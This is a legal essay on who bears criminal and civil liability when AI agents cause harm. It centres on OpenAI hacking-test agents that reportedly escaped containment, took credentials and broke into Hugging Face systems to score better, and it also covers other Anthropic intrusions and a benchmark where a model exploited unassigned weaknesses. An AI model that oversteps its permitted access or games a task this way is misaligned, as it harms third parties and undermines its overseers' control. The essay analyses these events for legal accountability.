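The case establishes that people can be guilty of what their program does after they have stopped directing it, but it is a much weaker precedent for an agent that escapes from a test. Morris designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords, and was surprised only by the scale of the damage, whereas OpenAI says it did not expect its agent to get in at all. The company could also cite the opinion in its defense, because the judges relied on a Senate report in which Congress said it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

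The law firm Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021) describes the newer case, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*. The owner of a 2011 Porsche Panamera alleged that a remote software update had made the car's communications unit restart almost continuously, which drained the battery. Porsche asked a federal court in Georgia to dismiss the claim, arguing that the owner had not shown that Porsche, rather than the radio company Sirius XM, intended to send anything to the car. The court refused, writing that to show intent, the owner only needed to show that the access was not "a careless or inadvertent mistake".

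This standard is easy to meet, but it arguably excludes mistakes such as an accidental escape. The ruling also came in a civil case before any evidence was presented, when the judge had to assume that the owner's allegations were true. One allegation was that Porsche had deliberately sent the update or helped to send it. In both *Morris* and *Bowen*, the defendant allegedly meant to get in but did not mean to break anything.

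A prosecutor's best evidence would be what OpenAI's staff knew in early July. Cohen and colleagues, writing on 3 August, dated the escape to 9 July, two days before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. But LASST's complaint, which came after OpenAI's technical report, alleges that the agents were on the internet by 26 May and controlled an internal software tool called Artifactory by 26 June. It also alleges that OpenAI took that installation offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and that the agents quickly built a new message board. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the resulting allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were "running amok".

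If that is right, the escape of 10 and 11 July looks much less like an accident. It could still fall short of intention, because a person who restarts a test knowing that agents might break out may only be taking a risk. The prosecutor would need to show that someone knew a break-in was practically certain, and then persuade a court that this amounts to intending it. Above the Law compares the test to a crash test, in which engineers commit no crime by deliberately removing the brakes, and points out that OpenAI had tried to keep its models contained. The comparison is weaker if agents had already escaped once that summer and the people running the test knew it.

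### Whose mind counts as the company's

Federal law makes it easy to convict a company for a human employee's crime. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Later courts have applied the rule even when the employee broke company policy. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court also let jurors combine what different employees knew, so that a company could not avoid liability by dividing information among them. Courts have been much less willing to find criminal intent by combining the states of mind of several innocent employees.

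If a human agent, meaning a person who acts on the company's behalf, has a guilty mind, the law can attribute it to the company. An AI agent is not a person in law, so it has no guilty mind to attribute. This makes no difference if a manager tells it to break into a competitor's servers, because federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as though they had done it themselves. The manager has the intent, and the law attributes it to the company.

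The problem arises when no human wanted the break-in. Suppose OpenAI had asked a human security tester to take the same hacking test, and the tester had stolen the answers from Hugging Face against instructions. The tester would be guilty, and OpenAI could be too if the tester had acted partly to do well at the job. When an AI agent takes the same steps for the same apparent reason, there may be no offender.

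METR found that some agents' logged reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", according to the complaint, and another agent's reasoning described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Those words would be strong evidence of knowledge if an employee had written them in an email, but in an agent's log they may prove only that the model could produce an accurate description of what it was doing.

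One response is to judge intent by how an agent functions. Above the Law cites the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that legal intent should not depend on metaphysics. On that approach, an agent that searches for a way into a server and uses it has intended to get in. A prosecutor would still need a rule attributing that intent to the company. Under the employee rule, a company could be convicted even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. That is harsh, but companies already face the same risk with human staff.

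### The British version of the offence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises the same difficulty, with stricter wording. A person commits an offence under section 1 only if they cause a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concluded that this intention appeared to be missing, and that the Act was less straightforward to apply to a reckless or negligent failure of containment. It also identified a possible gap in the legislation and raised the question of whether releasing a system that can do real cyber harm should itself be an offence.

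The Act does contain recklessness offences. Section 3 covers a person who does or causes an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether it will impair the computer. But the person must know at the time that the act is unauthorised, so recklessness again applies only to the consequences.

British law has also traditionally made it harder to find a guilty mind in a large company. Under *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the person with the guilty mind generally had to be senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". In 2023, Parliament began widening the rule to cover senior managers. This helps prosecutors if an executive approved an intrusion, but not if nobody did.

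Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closer to an alternative. It allows a court to find a company at fault if its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated a breach, so prosecutors do not always have to find one guilty manager. They must still attribute the prohibited act to the company through an employee, agent or officer. A court would have to decide whether software can be an "agent" in that sense or is a tool that an employee was using.

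### Negligence and the growing record of incidents

Victims can also sue under the US hacking statute, but they usually need to have lost at least $5,000 in a year. Cohen and colleagues think victims could win damages this way by arguing recklessness or foreseeability. But the route is narrow, because a civil claimant still has to prove one of the same offences, including intentional access, though only on the balance of probabilities. The statute also rules out civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and many people would describe a badly contained model as negligently designed.

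Ordinary negligence law has neither restriction, and nobody at the company needs to have wanted or known about the break-in. The claimant has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company was careless, and that the carelessness caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

A well-known formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) makes the role of foresight explicit. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

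*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that completely sealing off a hacking test costs $2 million and that a break-in would cost outsiders $10 million. Skipping the seal is negligent if the expected loss exceeds $2 million, which happens when a reasonable engineer would put the chance of an escape above 20%. If the reasonable estimate is 5%, the expected loss is only $500,000, so skipping the seal is not negligent. After several published escapes, the estimate might rise to 40%, which makes the expected loss $4 million and the same decision negligent. Juries rarely see this formula, but it shows how a decision that was once acceptable can become negligent within months.

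Claimants generally have to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A developer whose agents escape through a different piece of software therefore gains little by arguing that the route was new. Incidents at other companies also make a harm foreseeable, once a reasonable developer would have heard of them. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic discovered its own intrusions because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its test records, and two of the three victims had not noticed anything. After that, it became hard for any large developer to argue that checking old test runs was an unusual precaution. Because each incident makes similar harm more foreseeable, the earliest victims have the weakest claims on this point and later victims have stronger ones.

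Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment and containment measures whenever they reduce safeguards, because the record can defeat a charge of recklessness. The same record can also prove that the company foresaw the danger, so it helps the defence only if the precautions match the risks it describes.

Purely financial losses are also hard to recover in negligence. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover in negligence for income they lost without injury to people or property. Hugging Face would reply that the agents altered its systems, which is closer to property damage. An organisation that only lost customers because of an agent would find it harder to recover. Negligence is not always the easier claim. In *Bowen*, the judge dismissed the car owner's negligence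 claim but let the hacking and trespass claims continue.

Even a careful company may do harm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. If it cannot, some victims will bear losses that no breach of duty caused. American law already imposes strict liability for activities such as blasting, which remain very dangerous even when done carefully. A claimant could argue that running hacking agents without their usual safeguards is such an activity. Developers would answer that proper isolation makes the tests safe, but a company that had also pleaded that nobody could have prevented the escape would find the two arguments hard to reconcile.

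### The agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a victim would no longer have to prove that an engineer was careless.

The employee analogy fits the facts of the Hugging Face intrusion well. Courts in California ask whether the employee's wrong was a typical or broadly incidental risk of the employer's business, and an employer can be liable even if it had forbidden the act. OpenAI had assigned its agents to hack, and they hacked the wrong target to score better, so they were pursuing the assigned task by prohibited means. An employer is usually not liable when an employee pursues a private grudge, but nothing in the reported facts suggests anything comparable.

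Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to an AI agent because it makes one person liable for another person's wrong. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is an instrument of the person using it. On this view, the AI agent has committed no wrong for which the company could be vicariously liable. A court that wanted to treat the AI agent like an employee would also need a standard of conduct for it. The court could compare it with a careful human doing the same job, though an AI agent makes some mistakes that no human would and avoids others that most humans make.

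Treating the agent as an instrument does help victims in one way, because the company cannot then present the agent as an independent party for whom it is not responsible. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. But the case concerned misleading information given to a customer, and liability for that did not require anyone to have intended the error or known of it.

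### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has put a similar principle into legislation. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the section applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section defines AI as an engineered or machine-based system that varies in autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs.

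The section still lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. A developer can therefore argue that a user gave the agent a dangerous instruction, that the victim left its systems unsecured, or that no reasonable company would have expected the harm.

The other arguments were preserved after a dispute over the bill, AB 316. Business groups feared that banning the autonomy defence would exclude any evidence of how an AI system had behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to a California Legislature analysis. The committee had found no example of a defendant using the autonomy defence successfully, so the law mostly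 blocks a future argument and does not overturn an existing rule. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

Section 1714.46 does not mention the mental element of a claim, such as knowledge. A defence is a reason to excuse a defendant after the plaintiff has made out a case, whereas knowledge, where a rule requires it, is part of the plaintiff's case. The committee wrote that plaintiffs still had to establish every element of their claims. One of the bill's own supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said that it would not make cases any easier to prove. OpenAI therefore may not argue that the agents acted by themselves, but it may argue that the plaintiff has not proved that OpenAI knew. A judge will have to decide how far OpenAI can use evidence of the agents' independence to support its argument about knowledge.

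The section also refers to harm to the plaintiff. OpenAI could argue that the agents harmed Hugging Face, and that LASST chose to spend dozens of hours of staff time briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public.

### The state hacking law

LASST uses section 1714.46 alongside California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the Penal Code. Section 502's wording suits a case about agents better than the federal statute's. The section makes it an offence to access a computer "knowingly and without permission" or to cause someone or something else to access it (Justia, *CA Penal Code § 502*, 2024). The wording on causing access covers a company that acts through software. Knowledge is also easier to prove than intention, and American courts often accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge.

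A company can also learn during an incident that it lacks permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the California law by continuing after Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop, because it then knew it had no permission. A developer that learns its agents are inside someone's servers and lets them continue would be in a similar position. The timing of OpenAI's internal alerts may therefore matter more than anything its engineers planned in advance.

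The victim's own claim would be simpler than LASST's. The Judicial Council of California's model civil jury instruction, *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act* (2025), requires a plaintiff to own or lease the computer or data and to show that a knowing and prohibited act, in most cases done without its permission, was a substantial factor in causing it harm. An owner can recover what it reasonably spent on checking its systems, and perhaps its lawyers' fees. Punitive damages are available for a wilful violation if there is clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Hugging Face has three years to sue from the intrusion or from its discovery of the damage, which gives it until about July 2029.

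The Act also exempts acts within the scope of a person's lawful employment, if they are reasonably necessary to the work. An engineer could argue that running the test was necessary, but it would be much harder to argue that taking another company's credentials was. The criminal penalties are small for a company, which cannot go to prison. The maximum fine for causing unauthorised access is $10,000, even if the victim spent far more investigating the access.

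### Product liability in America and Europe

Under American product liability law, the seller of a defective product can be strictly liable, including to bystanders who never bought it. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a Character.AI chatbot to continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to the extent they concerned the app's design. That helps people injured by a commercial agent, but it does less for Hugging Face, because the agents were running in an internal test and one of the models was an unreleased prototype. A company is not the seller of a product it has not put on sale. Strict product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss.

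The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly counts software as a product and covers AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

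The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they assess whether it is defective. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. This is close to California's ban on the autonomy defence, but under the directive the claimant does not have to prove fault. Manufacturers can still argue in their defence that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can remove this defence in some circumstances.

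The losses it covers are much narrower than the conduct. Only natural persons can claim, and they can claim for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes

Under the directive, a family could claim for photographs that an agent wiped, but a company that lost a month of engineers' time because an agent broke into its servers could claim nothing. Nor could someone who lost only money, for example because an agent made a bad purchase. The clearest victims of the 2026 intrusions were organisations, so the directive would not have compensated them even if it had already applied.

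In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a companion AI Liability Directive, which would have helped businesses as well as individuals bring fault-based claims under national law. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Business victims in Europe therefore depend on national law, which varies. French law, for example, makes people liable without fault for damage done by things in their keeping, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers intangible things such as software.

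### Does existing law suffice?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should mostly leave the law alone. He writes that general rules about injury, contract and crime remained workable after the arrival of the printing press and the elevator, and can also handle AI. He adds that legislators who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and that large companies are well placed to shape the resulting rules. He uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a case study of the dangers of technology-specific law.

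The civil cases give this view a good deal of support. A tribunal decided the Air Canada chatbot case under the old law of misrepresentation, without any theory of machine agency. Courts can also apply negligence law to new facts, and a jury does not need a new statute to decide whether a company should have sealed off a hacking test.

Scholars on the other side speak of a "responsibility gap", which Alexander and colleagues define as a mismatch between how the law attributes responsibility and how people think it should. They expect it to produce convoluted rulings. The hacking offences are a good example, because legislators wrote them assuming that a person intended every purposeful break-in, and AI agents have made that assumption unreliable.

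Congress chose to leave out careless access, and a human engineer whose ordinary program entered a stranger's computer by mistake would be innocent too, so this result does not show that the criminal law has failed. Whether the same leniency makes sense for a company that sets hundreds of capable hacking agents to work is a policy question that courts cannot easily answer by stretching the word "intentionally". The case for new legislation is strongest there and for businesses that lose money but cannot prove carelessness. It is weaker for negligence, where the main obstacles are evidence and cost.

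### What courts have yet to decide

Some points are no longer in serious doubt. A company that directs an agent to break into a computer is as responsible as if an employee had typed the commands, and a defendant in a Californian civil case cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defence. In the EU, software placed on the market under the new directive counts as a product.

It remains an open question whether a company intentionally accesses a computer when only its agent was trying to get in. Cohen and colleagues found no ruling on how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, and by early December none had been reported in the cases over the 2026 incidents. The courts in those cases also had not decided whether an agent's written reasoning can count as a company's knowledge, or whether vicarious liability extends to software.

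The LASST case could produce the first answers, but an early ruling may decide less than it appears to. If OpenAI asks the judge to dismiss the complaint, the judge will generally have to assume that LASST's factual allegations are true, including that OpenAI knew. A victory for LASST at that stage would establish that such a claim is legally possible, but the question of what OpenAI actually knew would remain for trial. *Bowen* reached the same point in 2021. The parties then proposed a settlement, as Seyfarth later reported.

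## When do police and prosecutors charge the company?

Courts can settle what counts as a company's intent only if someone brings a case, and in criminal law prosecutors decide whether to bring one. In the United States they have four main options. They can decline to charge anyone, usually without giving reasons. They can charge an individual, such as the employee most directly involved in the harm or the manager who approved the risk. They can charge the company. Or they can make a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge against the company but suspend it, often for three years, while the company pays a penalty, accepts a statement of facts and changes its practices. If it complies, prosecutors drop the charge and the company avoids a conviction. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, except that prosecutors file no charge in court.

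### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed to take over if the system failed, was behind the wheel.

The fullest official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault. The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact,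 too late to avoid her. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only lessen the impact, and relied on the driver to step in.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

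Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. In the autumn of 2017 it cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 drivers using their phones, fired nine and retrained the rest.

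Vasquez's own phone was streaming a television show during the trip. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

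That ranking does not explain why only one party faced a charge. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. If Volvo's simulation is right, the car's factory braking system would probably have done the same. Both safeguards had to be missing for Herzberg to die as she did, and Uber had disabled the factory braking system.

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the case went to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai county attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no further explanation. According to Smart Cities Dive, she doubited that the video accurately showed the crash, and recommended that an expert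 work out what Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, would or should have seen. The NTSB adopted its final report, which included findings on Uber's safety culture, eight months after her letter.

We can only infer Polk's reasons. Proving intent can't have been the obstacle, because negligent homicide in Arizona requires only that the accused failed to notice a substantial risk of death, and that this failure was a gross departure from reasonable care. Attributing the crime to the company may have been harder. Arizona's criminal code generally makes a company guilty of a serious offence only if its directors or senior managers committed, ordered or recklessly tolerated the conduct, which is narrower than the federal rule. Sending drivers out alone was a management decision, but a prosecutor would have had to show that it was a gross departure from reasonable care when there were no federal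 safety standards for automated driving and Arizona did not review test plans before cars went on the road.

British prosecutors would have had a more suitable offence in corporate manslaughter, which doesn't require them to find one guilty manager. An organisation commits it if it causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and the way senior managers ran the organisation was a substantial part of that breach.

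The case against Vasquez ended more than five years after the crash. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a colleague. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", as LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reported. Her plea avoided a trial, in which a jury would have considered Uber's staffing decisions. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

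### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash, which at the time of writing had led only to talk of charges against the driver. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

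One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News coverage concentrated on human error, and the operators had shut off emergency pumps that they should have left running. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor core. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Plant managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but objects to explaining the accident by those mistakes alone.

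Vasquez fits the idea only in part. She could have stopped the car by braking, and company rules forbade her to use a phone, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. People are bad at staying alert through hours of uneventful supervision. Uber designed a job that required it, then removed the colleague who might have kept her attentive, so her guilt does not clear the company.

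If prosecutors regularly charge only the nearest employee, companies have a reason to keep a human nominally in charge, whether or not that person can do much. Britain has partly removed this incentive for cars. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and the company behind the system is accountable to a regulator. The immunity does not cover safety drivers in test cars, so it would not have helped Vasquez.

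### Driverless cars and traffic tickets

Police in San Bruno, California, pulled over an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, after it made an illegal U-turn. The car stopped for the lights and siren, and officers spoke to a Waymo representative through its communication system. Particle News reported that they could not issue a ticket because there was no driver and the form did not provide for that.

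AB 1777, a 2024 California law, created a substitute for the traffic ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to give an autonomous vehicle's manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The notice also differs from a ticket in ways other than who receives it.

| | Ticket to a human driver | Notice to the company |
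|---|---|---|
| Immediate penalty | A fine | None specified |
| Who informs the licensing authority | Courts and police | The company, within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger to others |
| Repeated violations | Suspension of the driver's licence after a set number | No set number; the DMV decides whether to act |
| Who is affected in the end | One driver | Possibly the whole fleet |

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, pointed out that the police do not have to send the DMV a copy of a notice, and that it is not clear how an officer could check that the notice arrived. The DMV therefore depends on a company to report its own violations. It can restrict or revoke the permit of a company that fails to do so, but only if it learns of the failure.

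The notice can do more than a ticket because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. If one car misreads a construction zone, the others will probably misread it too, so acting against a single car would be pointless. The DMV can ask for the car's video and driving data and then act against the permit that covers the whole fleet. Its only formal options used to be suspending or revoking the permit, and it had taken action against only two manufacturers, Pony.AI and Cruise. Since April 2026 it has also been able to shrink a fleet, limit its hours or roads, or require a human in the car.

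The DMV soon used these powers to bar Waymo from every freeway in the state, starting on 11 November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. The company also restricted its freeway driving in other states while it reviewed its performance. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the California ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems.

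A parking ticket doesn't require a driver, so Waymo can be fined when its cars park illegally. Between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 the company received more than 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco and owed $957,008, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). By September 2025 it was making over a million passenger trips a month in California, and at that rate the fines come to about five cents a trip. "The amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo," the safety researcher Phil Koopman told Electrek (2026). The number of tickets kept rising as the fleet grew, whereas the freeway ban immediately changed where the cars drove.

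The DMV could impose that ban without proving what anybody at Waymo intended. It needed only to find a hazard, which is one reason a licensing authority can act within days. The DMV had this power because Waymo needs a permit to carry passengers in California. A developer that tests an AI agent on its own computers does not usually need a permit.

### Why prosecutors hold back

Under the federal rule, a company can be guilty because of one employee's crime, so prosecutors could charge large companies much more often than they do. Under Justice Department guidelines, they should also weigh factors such as the company's cooperation, whether civil or regulatory remedies would be adequate, and the harm that a prosecution would do to employees, customers and others who did nothing wrong.

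Lawyers usually illustrate that last concern with Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In March 2002 the department indicted it for obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies in August. Most of its roughly 28,000 employees in the United States had never worked on Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong, but by then little of the firm remained. Prosecutors could learn from this that a charge may destroy a company, and that a conviction may not last without solid proof of the mental element.

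Andersen was unusual, however, because its business depended on trust in its audits, and a felony conviction barred it from auditing public companies. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. An AI developer might lose government contracts after a conviction, but its other customers could keep using its models. The fear of another Andersen is probably a weaker reason for restraint than prosecutors' frequent references to it suggest.

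Cost and access to evidence matter more. A large company's records may run to millions of documents, and prosecutors often rely on the company's own lawyers to search them, interview staff and hand over the results. Prosecutors depend on the company even more when AI agents are involved. Anthropic's intrusions, for example, became known only because the company reviewed its own test records. If developers expect to be indicted whenever they report such a discovery, some will stop looking. But leniency encourages reporting only if companies that keep quiet risk prosecution.

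The Justice Department's Criminal Division tries to resolve this by rewarding companies that confess early. Under its policy as revised in May 2025, it will generally decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must report before there is an imminent threat of exposure or investigation. OpenAI would have trouble meeting that condition, because it identified itself five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement.

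In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Brandon Garrett, a law professor who has built a public database of federal corporate prosecutions, counted 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors also charged an individual officer or employee in only about a third of those cases. The reverse happened in Tempe, where the employee was convicted and the company was not charged. Large companies seem to receive agreements for fraud or bribery that benefited the business, whereas in a fatal accident there is often one person whose mistake is easy to identify.

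Convictions of companies are rare and have become rarer. According to the US Sentencing Commission, federal courts sentenced about 300 organisations in the 2000 fiscal year, 90 in 2021 and 99 in 2022, compared with some 64,000 individuals in 2022. Most of the convicted organisations are small businesses, so the figures for large companies are even lower. The counts exclude companies with deferred prosecution agreements because they were not convicted.

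Boeing made such a deal in a case that also involved software acting without a pilot's command. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control program repeatedly pushed their noses down. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because employees had misled regulators about the program. It suspended the charge in return for more than $2.5 billion. Less than a tenth of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors charged only one individual, technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

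In 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and in 2025 the two sides replaced the plea with a non-prosecution agreement. The judge dismissed the charge that November, leaving Boeing without a conviction, though it had paid a great deal of money.

### Why nobody has charged OpenAI

On 3 August 2026, Schneier raised the question of charges and wrote that if a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, the result would have been an international crisis. The comparison implies that OpenAI's nationality and standing protected it. This is hard to test, because American indictments of Chinese hackers have concerned people accused of breaking in on purpose. If prosecutors did charge a Chinese laboratory over an accidental escape, that would be good evidence that the need to prove intent is not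 what keeps them from charging OpenAI.

Replies to Schneier and later commentary mostly blamed the statute. One reader of the blog wrote that the intrusion looked more like recklessness than intent, and that there should be a prosecution but would not be one. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the software developer Laurie Voss surveyed the legal commentary and similarly concluded that there was nobody to charge, because nobody at OpenAI had told the model to go near Hugging Face. Voss thought this "cannot possibly be right", and compared it to a bot that robs a bank after its owner has told it only to make as much money as possible.

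The same essay describes how aggressively prosecutors have used the hacking law against individuals. They charged the activist Aaron Swartz with thirteen counts for downloading academic papers in bulk, and in 2024 they indicted a freelance journalist, Tim Burke, over unaired Fox News footage. Swartz and Burke both meant to get the material they obtained. The statute Congress wrote covers a deliberate download but may not cover an accident, even a much more damaging one. The silence about OpenAI therefore looks like favouritism next to these cases, but it supports a complaint about the law at least as well as one about the prosecutors.

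Cohen and colleagues are less sure that the statute protects OpenAI, since they see a plausible case for recklessness. Some of the best evidence comes from the company's own research. On 11 May 2026, two months before the intrusion, OpenAI staff co-authored a paper on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that the agents were later trying to beat. According to Voss, GPT-5.5 captured 210 targets in the paper's tests, but 90 did not count because the model had used a different weakness from the one assigned. When the researchers turned on OpenAI's normal safety filters, the filters blocked every attempt at an exploit. OpenAI therefore ran the July test without the filters despite published evidence that its models strayed from the assigned route and that the filters stopped them. A jury could call that reckless, but it would still have to find that the access was intentional.

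Hugging Face's attitude also matters because, under federal guidelines, prosecutors are supposed to consider victims' interests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said publicly that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and a defence lawyer could quote that statement to a jury. Prosecutors can go ahead without a victim's support, but they would be spending years on an untested legal theory for a victim that had not asked for a prosecution.

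Schneier also predicted that even national regulation would be "neutered by the massive amounts of money sloshing around in these companies", in comments quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a Harvard research centre. His forecast was about lawmaking, and no public evidence connects OpenAI's wealth to a prosecutor's decision. Prosecutors may not have made a decision. Federal investigations are usually secret, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, which here means until July 2031.

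### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, six weeks before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the federal laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization".

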